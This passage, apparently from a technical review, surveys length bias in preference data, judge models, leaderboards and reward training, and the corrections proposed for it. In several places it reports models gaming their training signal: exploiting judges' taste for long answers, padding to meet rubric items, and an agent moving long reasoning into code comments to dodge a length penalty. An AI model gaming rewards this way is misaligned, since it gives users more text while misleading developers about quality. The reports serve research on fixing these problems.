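One reply to these objections is to vary λ by task, setting it high for looking up a fact and low for tutoring. The PARADISE method suits this because it can estimate new weights for each task from users' ratings. Imai and colleagues' results are another reason not to use a single λ. In their study, shorter sessions tended to go with better data visualisations, but not with better write-ups of related research. The weakness of this approach is that tasks can be hard to tell apart. A request to explain photosynthesis could come from a student revising for an exam or from a parent who needs one sentence to check homework.

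Another reply is to penalize time only when the task succeeds. In the restaurant example, a success would earn 20 minus the number of turns, and a failure would earn zero however long it took. The system that has used 5 turns and has a 30% chance of success after 8 more would now continue, because it has a 30% chance of earning 7 points and would earn zero by stopping. But it would also continue at a 1% chance, keeping the caller on the line for 8 more turns with almost no hope, because the rule removes any incentive to give up. The rule also needs a minimum score for success, because a success after more than 20 turns would otherwise score below zero and the system would do better to fail on purpose. A reasonable compromise might be to penalize time in failed conversations too, but less than in successful ones.

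Alternatively, the user can set λ. LookOut let people enter their own utilities or directly choose the two probabilities at which it would start to ask and start to act. A chat assistant could offer a similar setting, or infer λ from a remark such as "I only have two minutes". This would deal with the photosynthesis problem, because the parent and the student could each say what they wanted. It would also complicate training. An assistant trained at a single λ learns habits that suit that λ, so the developer would have to train it at many values and tell it each time which one applied. Most people would probably never touch the setting, so the developer would still have to choose a default.

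## Preference data: do raters, judge models and leaderboards favour longer answers?

Ordinary preference training has no λ. Whether it lengthens answers depends on which answers win the comparisons it learns from, and in most public datasets the longer answer wins somewhat more often. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the longer answer won in three datasets. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for the evaluation part of a fourth, OpenAssistant. If length made no difference, the longer answer would win about 50% of the time.

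| Dataset | Where the preference comes from | Longer answer preferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | People comparing answers to general questions | 55.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical questions | 59.6% |
| OpenAssistant | People comparing assistants' answers | 59.8% |
| RLCD | No comparison; a model wrote one good and one bad answer | 63.1% |

The RLCD figure has little to do with human taste, because RLCD produced the worse answers by adding instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt. The model evidently tended to write less when told to be unhelpful.

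Some datasets show a smaller preference for longer answers, or none. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that in a widely used set of human choices from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the preferred answers were only slightly longer on average. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared human and model raters across several languages, found that both slightly favoured longer answers, people a little more than models. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words.

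So the shorter answer still wins about four times in ten, even in the datasets where people favour length.

### More content or more words

The percentages above include preferences for longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, an answer might be longer because it warns that bleach will damage the wool, or because it makes each point twice. A rater who prefers the first to a short answer is judging well, but a rater who prefers the second is probably responding to length itself. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length, but leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length at all, since people often want the detail.

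To tell whether length or content drives a preference, researchers have to change each independently. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, do this with two kinds of rewritten answer. In one, they add or remove filler and repetition while keeping the meaning. In the other, they remove or replace information while keeping the length roughly constant. If a reward model scores A above B, but reverses that ranking when A is shortened without losing any meaning, length was driving the choice. They flag a pair as length-biased when more than half of the altered versions reverse the ranking. The method depends on the quality of the rewriting, because a sentence treated as filler may make a hard point easier to follow. Cai and colleagues rebuilt their evaluation data in a similar way, using GPT-4o to rewrite each pair twice so that the preferred answer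 was the longer one in one version and the shorter one in the other.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 judge altered versions of its own answers. Answers repeated three times lost more often than the originals, and so did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be detailed beat the originals, which beat answers written to be concise. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers carry more information. The results for repetition and irrelevant detail show that GPT-4 wasn't judging by length alone. But the detailed answers had both more information and more words, so that comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

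Most of these controlled tests use models as raters. There is less evidence on people, though *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that, among deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short.

### Judge models from 2023 to 2026

A *judge model* is a language model that rates or compares other models' answers. Developers use judge models because human raters are slow and expensive. An early study, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito et al., 2023), found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. The result is still widely cited, but the models it describes are now more than three years old.

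Newer studies conflict, partly because they measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on a standard set of answer pairs and correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length. The largest correlation was 0.0103, which is practically zero. But the pairs were ordinary answers that differed in content as well as length, so a judge that rewards useful detail and punishes padding could show a correlation near zero because the two tendencies cancel out.

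Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge was supposed to call a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

- Claude Sonnet 4: −0.12
- GPT-4o: −0.04
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: +0.24
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: +0.40
- Llama 3.3-70B: +0.44

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts, so it is weak evidence of a preference for shorter answers. One summary in the paper describes all five models as preferring the shorter answer, which contradicts these figures. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was cut off partway. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even those that didn't favour expanded answers could detect missing content.

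*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) is the most informative test of current judge models. It uses 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. A model padded one of the answers with redundant sentences. Every judge had instructions to ignore length.

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the clearer answer 86% of the time when neither answer was padded. This fell to 72% when the worse answer was padded and rose to 95% when the better one was, so it favoured longer answers. The five judges from 2026 penalised padding instead. Padding the worse answer barely affected their accuracy, but padding the better one cut their median accuracy from 97% to 85%. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy fell from 94% to 75%.

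Lukassen and colleagues call this a bias because the padded answer is still the clearer one and the judges had been told to disregard length. From the reader's point of view, the penalty is at least partly deserved, since padding takes time to read. But it seems too large when a judge switched to a muddled explanation to avoid a few redundant sentences.

This doesn't mean that current judges favour the shortest sufficient answer. The padding in this test was empty, whereas the extra text in DeepSeek's reply about Jupiter was true and informative. A judge could dislike repetition and still prefer the reply that mentions the Great Red Spot. The instructions that Lukassen and colleagues used would encourage this preference, because they list "depth" and "level of detail" among the things to consider. To test for it, researchers would need pairs in which the longer answer adds correct facts that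 the user has no use for.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to baseline answers. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the source of the baseline answers. For each of 805 instructions, the judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer and gives the probability that the tested model's is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

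Developers could raise this number just by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term captures how good the model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

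φ · tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for that model. The tanh function makes the effect level off. An answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline gets 76% of the maximum effect, and one that is two standard deviations longer gets 96%.

After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the win probability for every instruction and average the results. For example, if the model and instruction terms add up to 0 and the length term is 0.6, setting the length term to zero lowers the win probability from 65% to 50%.

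To see how well this worked, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. These are the win rates for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Score | Told to be brief | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
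| | Length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| | Length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| | Length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Before the length control, one sentence in the prompt asking for brief or detailed answers could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. With the control, the difference was about 10 points, nearly all of it because asking for brevity lowered the score. The difference almost disappeared for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 it only shrank from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining difference may be fair, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

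The control has other weaknesses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's controlled score between 23% and 29% by changing the length the model was told to aim for. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that, to estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length, the regression needs answers from the model of about that length, and AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has them. One model's answers in that study had become 1,883 characters longer on average, and for a model like that the estimate may be mostly extrapolation.

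Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by keeping baseline answers of several lengths and comparing each new answer with one of similar length. This requires more baseline answers, but it makes the judge's comparison fair on length.

Both approaches remove the advantage of longer answers without making length a disadvantage. If two models give equally good answers but one uses twice as many words, a length-controlled score ideally ranks them equal, even though a user in a hurry would prefer the shorter answers.

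### Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 episode

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. In August 2024 its operator, LMSYS, published *Does style matter?*, which examined why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude ranked so low.

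LMSYS responded with *style control*, which adds terms to the formula to account for differences in length and in markdown, the formatting that produces headings, bold text and lists. Each vote then depends on the difference in strength between the models plus the difference in style between their answers. The regression estimates these effects together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. If a model tends to win when its answers are longer and lose when they aren't, the regression attributes those wins to length. The ranking changed when LMSYS applied style control.

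In April 2025 Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised a second-place Arena score of 1417. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. In the Arena, that version tended to write long, chatty replies full of emoji. After complaints, the Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. They also published more than 2,000 of its contests and tightened their rules. The version that Meta had released ranked 32nd when they added it to the leaderboard.

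The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop of 30 places doesn't measure how much voters like long answers. But Meta had evidently tuned a model to the voters' taste, and people who relied on the ranking to choose a model would have downloaded one quite different from the one ranked.

Raters' taste in style extends beyond length and markdown. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues on the Arena team, extended style control to emoji and emotional tone after the team noticed that newer models were becoming more expressive. Arena cautions that this kind of analysis is observational and could miss other factors. For example, a cheerful tone might go along with better answers, and so might length. If better models write more because they know more, style control underrates them.

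### When readers spend their own time

Paid raters don't read on their own time, so evidence on what users want has to come from elsewhere. Arena voters are closer to ordinary users because they write their own prompts and aren't paid by the hour. But many are there to compare models and may not need the answer.

The upvotes in the Stack dataset may be a better source. Many people who vote on a technical answer presumably had the same problem and read the answer to solve it. They still favoured the longer answer 59.6% of the time, about as often as the raters in OpenAssistant. This suggests that people value detail even when they are reading on their own time, at least on technical questions, where a missing step can waste an hour. But upvotes also depend on which answer was posted first, and an expert who writes more may simply have taken more care.

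Limited evidence suggests that people prefer shorter answers to simple questions. Borisov and colleagues say this is often true for simple tasks, citing a 2024 study by Juneja and colleagues on what people want from explanations of search results. In an example from Hu and colleagues, where someone asks whether a tweet is offensive, people chose the concise answer and GPT-4, used as a judge, chose the wordier one.

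Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that could give better evidence. It shows people two answers side by side during their own conversations, then nudges them to continue with the model they preferred. They can decline, so someone who votes for the more impressive answer can still continue with the other model. The ranking controls for length, markdown and loading time. Most other rankings ignore loading time, even though waiting for an answer takes up the user's time.

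YapBench, the benchmark of needless length, uses no readers at all. Its makers judged for themselves how short an answer could be, and dropped or rewrote prompts when they kept disagreeing. A model's overall score averages its median surplus in three categories of prompt, and the categories turn out to matter a lot:

- On empty or unclear messages, where a short request for clarification is enough, GPT-5.2 wrote 190 extra characters. On simple factual questions it wrote about 50, and on one-line coding tasks 21.
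- Grok 4 Fast wrote about 154 extra characters on factual questions but fewer than 2 on coding tasks.

A single instruction to "be brief" might therefore fix a problem in one category without helping in another. YapBench also doesn't measure whether users would miss the extra text. For example, `wc -l file.txt` is a complete answer to someone who asks for a command to count the lines in a file, but a beginner might also want a sentence explaining what `-l` does.

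Even an unbiased vote doesn't record how much better the winning answer is or how much time it saves the user later. Suppose people prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. At 238 words a minute, the extra 200 words take about 50 seconds to read. If they spare half of users a follow-up question that would have taken two minutes, the longer answer saves 10 seconds on average. If they spare only one user in five, it adds 26 seconds. The votes could be identical in both cases, because raters vote before any follow-up question would come up.

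## What reward training does to answer length, and what the corrections achieve

People choose the longer answer only somewhat more often than the shorter one, but training on their choices can make an assistant's answers much longer. Singhal and colleagues measured this in 2023 by running RLHF on fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters, separately for each of three datasets (WebGPT, Stack and RLCD). Much of the later research starts from their results.

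| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer afterwards (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain due to longer answers | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the earlier model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the earlier model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

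To find how much of the gain came from length, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. A rise within a bin would mean that training had improved answers of similar length. On WebGPT, scores within bins hardly rose, and nearly all the gain came from longer answers. Few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths, so the team repeated the run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Length still explained about 85% of the gain. The lower share on Stack may partly reflect a cap on answer length that left those answers little room to grow.

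The last row of the table comes from a run in which a formula replaced the reward model:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

For WebGPT, the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target of 156 tokens. An answer of exactly that length scored 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. A panel of OpenAI models, used in place of human raters, rated the answers produced by training on this reward about as highly as those produced by training on the learned reward.

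Other runs suggest that RLHF does more than make answers longer. Keeping the longest of eight answers from the earlier model produced WebGPT answers that averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56%. Without the drift penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

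The comparison between 118 and 230 tokens may matter more to a reader. The extra 112 tokens are about 84 words, which take about 21 seconds to read, and they raised the win rate by only two percentage points.

### Seven countermeasures

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to limit length, and none worked on all three datasets. Four changed the reinforcement learning stage. Rescaling the rewards cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary training, practically a tie. With the same change, RLCD answers won only 41%. A length penalty made training fail on two datasets. On the third, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons. When training succeeded with any of these four changes, answers were still longer than before reinforcement learning.

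The other three corrections changed how the reward model learned. The best result came from discarding Stack pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, whatever the difference in length. This cut the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, below the model's average of 203 before reinforcement learning, and the shorter answers won 57% of comparisons against answers from ordinary training. But on WebGPT the balanced data left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD the reward followed length almost as closely as before.

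Balancing fell short because the reward models learned little from most pairs, giving the two answers nearly equal scores throughout training. When they scored one answer much higher, it was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the preferred answer. Length was apparently the easiest pattern in the data to learn.

### Later confirmations and revisions

Cai and colleagues found a cruder sign of the same problem. They took reward models trained on OpenAssistant and replaced each prompt with either the words "empty prompt" or a prompt from another conversation. The models still picked the same answer 85% to 92% of the time, so their choices depended very little on what the user had asked.

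DPO has no separate reward model, but it lengthens answers too. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on Anthropic's conversation data, where preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. The probabilities a DPO model assigns to an answer imply a score for that answer. This score had little or no relation to length for answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation for the model's own longer answers. The model had apparently extended the data's slight preference for longer answers to lengths at which it had no human judgments to correct it.

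Two studies from 2026 found the same growth in newer set-ups. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, training against a reward model doubled the average response length of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. Rescaling the rewards for length kept the average at 1,178, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* used a reward that scores how closely answers resemble an expert's. With the reward frozen, answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. When the researchers kept updating the reward during training, answers grew only from 553 tokens to 648, presumably because the updated reward stopped favoring length once the answers were longer than the expert's.

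Developers also train assistants against rubrics, which are checklists for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during such training. Longer answers met more of the items that required something to be present, but did no better or worse on items that required something to be absent. The study did not establish that the rubric caused the growth. If it did, training against the rubric gave users more text to read and more claims to check.

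Singhal and colleagues traced most of the growth in answer length to reward models, but later work has found that the training algorithm can add to it. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. In its original form, it divides each answer's effect by the answer's length, so it discourages each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a wrong 100-token answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites evidence that this lengthens incorrect outputs in particular.

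The choice of training problems also affects answer length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), one model's responses got longer when its training data included a set of maths problems and drastically shorter without them.

Reward training can also lengthen text that users don't read. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that when NVIDIA trained the model against a reward model that was given only the final answers, most of the extra length appeared in the reasoning before the answer. NVIDIA responded by penalizing the length of reasoning and answers separately. If a correction lowers the average number of generated tokens, that average alone can't show whether users have less to read or only a shorter wait.

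The length bias of reward models has changed too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was the longer one and 50% when it was the shorter one. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was shorter (75% to 85%) than when it was longer (56% to 71%). Like the 2026 judge models that penalised padding, they may overcorrect for length. Subtracting points for length would make these newer models worse.

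### A penalty per word

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each word, token or character:

corrected score = score − slope × length

Suppose a reward model gives a 150-word answer 1.0 and a 400-word answer 1.4, and a correction subtracts a fixed amount per word, called the slope. With a slope of 0.002, the short answer scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.6. With a slope of 0.001, the long answer scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.85. The ranking therefore depends on the slope, and it changes at 0.0016, which is the original gap of 0.4 divided by the 250 extra words.

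A length penalty that works for one reward model may not suit another, because reward models use different scales. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty, 0.001 per character, to many reward models. It usually helped, but it made one model's rankings of assistants worse and had no effect on another's. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length only from 0.29 to 0.21, partly because some models ended up favouring short answers.

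They proposed estimating the correction from the scores themselves, after the reward model has finished training. For any two answers,

corrected gap = original gap − gap between typical scores at those two lengths

where a local regression on answers of similar length supplies the typical scores. If 400-word answers typically score 0.5 more than 150-word ones, the long answer's lead of 0.4 becomes a deficit of 0.1. If they typically score only 0.25 more, it keeps a lead of 0.15. These are the same verdicts as with slopes of 0.002 and 0.001, but now the data choose between them.

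Calibration cut the average correlation to 0.02. It doesn't require retraining the reward model, and it processed 300,000 scored answers in 30 seconds on one processor. When Huang and colleagues used the uncalibrated scores to train Llama-3-8B by DPO, its answers grew from 1,967 characters to more than 2,400. They report that answers kept their original length with calibrated scores, and the length-controlled win rate was about 9.5 points higher than with uncalibrated scores. For Gemma 2, a Google model, the gain was about 7 points.

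Length calibration assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If 400-word answers score higher partly because they contain warnings and steps that people need, calibration removes the credit for those as well. This happens because the regression uses only scores and lengths, which don't show whether a long answer deserved its score.

The bias can also be nonlinear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. It then retrains the reward model to agree with human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction, alternating between the two networks every eight steps. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly.

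On a curve like that, the 150-word and 400-word answers, at roughly 200 and 530 tokens, would both lie on the flat part. The correction would subtract little or nothing from the longer answer's score, so the longer answer would win. A straight line fitted mostly to short answers would be too steep for this pair and could make the shorter one win.

### Teaching the reward model to separate length from quality

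*ODIN* (2024) builds the correction into the reward model, which gives each answer one score for quality and one for length and learns to predict people's choices from their sum. Training pushes the length score to follow the number of tokens and the quality score to be unrelated to it. The developer then trains the assistant on the quality score alone.

On OpenAssistant data, ODIN eliminated nearly all the correlation between reward and answer length, and accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Some bias toward longer answers remained, because when people had preferred the shorter answer, ODIN scored it higher only 45% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary reward model.

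The ODIN paper compares assistants at equal answer lengths, so its main result isn't a single before-and-after change in length. At most lengths, GPT-4 preferred answers from assistants trained with ODIN to those from assistants trained with an ordinary reward model, even one combined with a length penalty. In one of the few human evaluations in this area of research, eight college students compared answers to 60 prompts in each of three length groups and favoured ODIN in all three. The instructions asked them to consider brevity, but that can't have helped ODIN much because the average lengths matched.

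The rewritten answers that Kim and colleagues use to detect length bias can also help correct it. When trimming answer A makes a reward model switch its preference from A to B, they add B and the trimmed A to the training data, with B marked as better. They also pair answers with altered versions of equal length and mark the originals as better. In a sample of about 50,000 pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, 47% met their test for length bias, and these yielded about 412,000 new training pairs.

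Surprisingly, training with the original reward model didn't lengthen the assistant's answers, which averaged 2,061 characters before training and 2,048 after. The trained assistant had a length-controlled win rate of 19.0%. When the retrained reward model was used instead, answers averaged 1,118 characters and the win rate rose to 37.2%.

The reward model itself improved less than this suggests. On RewardBench, a standard set of pairs with a known better answer, its accuracy rose from 49% to 51%, no better than guessing. On Arena votes where people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, it rose from 25% to 49%. Kim and colleagues seem to have removed a strong bias toward longer answers without teaching the reward model to recognise good answers on these tests. The labels may be part of the reason, because "B is better than the trimmed A" was based on a reward model's scores and no person confirmed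 it.

Cai and colleagues instead teach the reward model to treat length as something a user can ask for. They keep the answer fixed and vary the prompt. For an answer that people preferred, they add to the prompt a length limit that the answer breaks, and train the reward model to score the answer lower than under the original prompt. For a rejected answer, they add a limit that the answer meets, and train the model to score it higher than under the original prompt. The same text gets two different scores, so its length alone can't explain the difference.

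Cai and colleagues' correction raised accuracy on test pairs rewritten to balance length from 54–61% to 70–73%, depending on the model. ODIN reached 56–68% on the same pairs. When Cai and colleagues trained a small assistant against two versions of the corrected reward model, its answers were less than half as long as with the uncorrected versions (308 against 671, and 277 against 597), and its win rates rose from 38% to 44% and from 40% to 49%. A reward model that takes length limits into account also suits users better than one that ignores length, since someone with two minutes and someone writing a report want different answers.

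### Length terms in direct preference optimisation

Since DPO trains directly on pairs, Park and colleagues put the penalty into its formula. Standard DPO widens a margin, m, that measures how much training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. Their version widens

m + α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

where α is the penalty per token. If the preferred answer is longer, the added term is positive, so the formula treats part of its win as already explained by length and training learns less from the pair. If the preferred answer is shorter, training learns more from it. With α at 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, a pair won by the shorter answer starts with about 2.7 times the influence of a pair won by the longer one.

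In a run on Anthropic's conversations, the length-penalised model ended with answers almost half as long as those from plain DPO and a higher win rate. Plain DPO had nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate never improved after that. Park and colleagues suspect that it quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward long answers and then failed to learn anything subtler. When answers of equal length were compared, the penalty raised win rates by nearly 20% on the conversations and 15% on summaries of Reddit posts. Without matching for length, the differences in win rate were small and not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the penalty shortened answers with little or no loss of quality.

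*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how DPO calculates an answer's probability so that the extra tokens of a longer answer count for less. The paper reports answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better scores.

### How the corrections compare

The fairest comparisons hold the assistant, data and judge constant. The curved-fit study did this with DPO, using each reward model to relabel the same 8,000 pairs. Length is in tokens, and the win rates control for it:

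| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B length | Win rate | Gemma 2 9B length | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 254 | 58.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 250 | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 214 | 58.0% |
| Curved fit | 174 | 62.2% | 189 | 59.5% |

Cai and colleagues compared plain DPO with Park and colleagues' length term and with their own response-conditioned version. Each cell shows average length, then the share of comparisons won against the model before DPO:

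| Model | Plain DPO | Length term | Response-conditioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 517, 33.5% | 583, 40.4% | 208, 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 261, 28.4% | 235, 34.2% | 228, 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base | 436, 46.3% | 466, 49.1% | 202, 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 248, 42.5% | 216, 42.6% | 205, 64.3% |

The length term made answers longer in two of the four models, although it is meant to shorten them. In another instance of the slope problem, Cai and colleagues used the settings recommended by Park and colleagues, who had chosen them for a smaller model and different data.

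In both tables, the newest method has the best result in every row or column, but the team that ran the test also developed that method and had the most reason to tune it well. ODIN's results differed between teams. Its developers found clear gains at equal length, and the curved-fit study found slight ones. Kim and colleagues, who rebuilt it on a model with 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of the original, found that it halved answer length but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. An independent comparison that ran each of these methods with equal care would be more useful than another new method.

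Several quite different corrections cut length by a quarter or more without lowering the win rate, so much of the text that ordinary training added evidently did little to improve quality in the judges' view. The assistants had at most 9 billion parameters, and nobody in these studies tested whether the results hold for the much larger models that most people use.

### Neutral length and a price on time

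All these win rates come from judge models that compared single answers, and none of the studies timed a reader or counted follow-up questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the curved fit cut the average answer by 80 tokens, or about 60 words, which take 15 seconds to read. Extra follow-up questions could have cancelled that gain, so the studies don't show that any correction saved users time.

Most of the corrections were designed to make length neutral, as length-controlled leaderboards do, rather than to save time. So they don't favour a 150-word answer over an equally good 400-word one, even though the extra 250 words take 63 seconds to read. An objective that counted the user's time against an answer would favour the short one unless the long one saved the user at least a minute later.

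The fitted slope measures how much a particular reward model overrates length, so it should be zero for an unbiased model. A penalty for reading time instead reflects how much the reader's time is worth, which doesn't depend on the reward model. In the earlier example, correcting with a slope of 0.001 left the long answer ahead by 0.15. A further penalty of 0.0006 per word for reading time would make the two scores equal, and anything higher would favour the short answer.

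Park and colleagues' penalty has the right form to account for users' time, because it subtracts α per token from the reward that people's preferences imply. But they chose α to control length. At 0.01 per token, an answer that takes 19 seconds longer to read loses one full point, enough to turn an even choice between two answers into odds of 73 to 27 in favor of the shorter one. A developer who based α on the value of users' time might well choose a much lower figure.

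### Cursor's penalty on effort

One commercial developer does charge for effort. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, which reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from March of that year, describes how the company trained the agent's model by reinforcement learning and subtracted this penalty from the reward:

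C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort as a weighted sum of the tokens the model spends on reasoning, tool calls and its final message, the tokens the tools return, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants k and q set how the penalty curves. The penalty always rises with x, but at a rate of (1 + kx)^(−q), so each additional unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before.

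If we choose k = 1 and q = 0.5 for illustration, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty, and the hundredth adds 0.10. An unnecessary file search therefore adds about eight times as much to the penalty in a task that needed almost no work as in one that has already taken 99 units.

Cursor reasons that people notice extra effort more on an easy task. They want a variable renamed at once but expect a large redesign to take a while. A constant penalty strong enough to stop the model from wasting time on the renaming could also push it to abandon the redesign. The curved penalty lets the model work quickly on easy requests and think longer on hard ones without anyone labeling them by difficulty.

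The curve follows how impatient a user is likely to feel, so it penalizes an extra minute less at the end of a long task, even though that minute takes just as much of the user's time. A fixed penalty per minute would count every minute of delay equally. The curve may be a sensible choice if people do other things during long tasks, but it gives the model little reason to avoid wasting effort once it has already used a lot.

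Cursor found that the penalty encouraged the model to make several tool calls in parallel. An agent that needs three files can request them over three turns or all in one. Requesting them together takes the same number of calls but fewer turns, which lowers x. It should also reduce waiting, since the calls run at the same time. Cursor's description of the penalty gives no before-and-after figures for effort or waiting, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

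Penalties on effort can also move text to places they don't measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. Cursor saw its model begin to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and added other rewards to stop this. The company doesn't attribute the comments to the length penalty, but a developer reading the code would have had to get through them whatever their cause.

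Most of x is also the agent's work, and only the final message is written for the user. The formula leaves out the time a developer spends reviewing the changes, answering the agent's questions or explaining the task again. An agent could lower x by skipping a test run, and the developer would then have to do the testing unless the rest of the reward penalized the omission.

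## Training with simulated users and an effort penalty

A short answer that misses the point can take more of the user's time than a longer one that gets it right. A length penalty on single answers doesn't include this extra time, because each training example ends before the user replies. Developers have to train an assistant on whole conversations to penalize it for the corrections it causes.

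Training this way takes many conversations. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng and colleagues used about 30,000 for their coding tasks alone. Researchers therefore simulate the user, as the builders of the telephone systems did, but with a second language model.

### What the simulated user knows

The simulated user has to know something that the assistant doesn't, or the assistant would have nothing to ask about. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as the assistant and had a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B, play the user. They gave it different private information for each kind of task:

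| Task | What the simulated user knows | What it may tell the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition maths | The correct answer | That an answer is wrong, and at which step |
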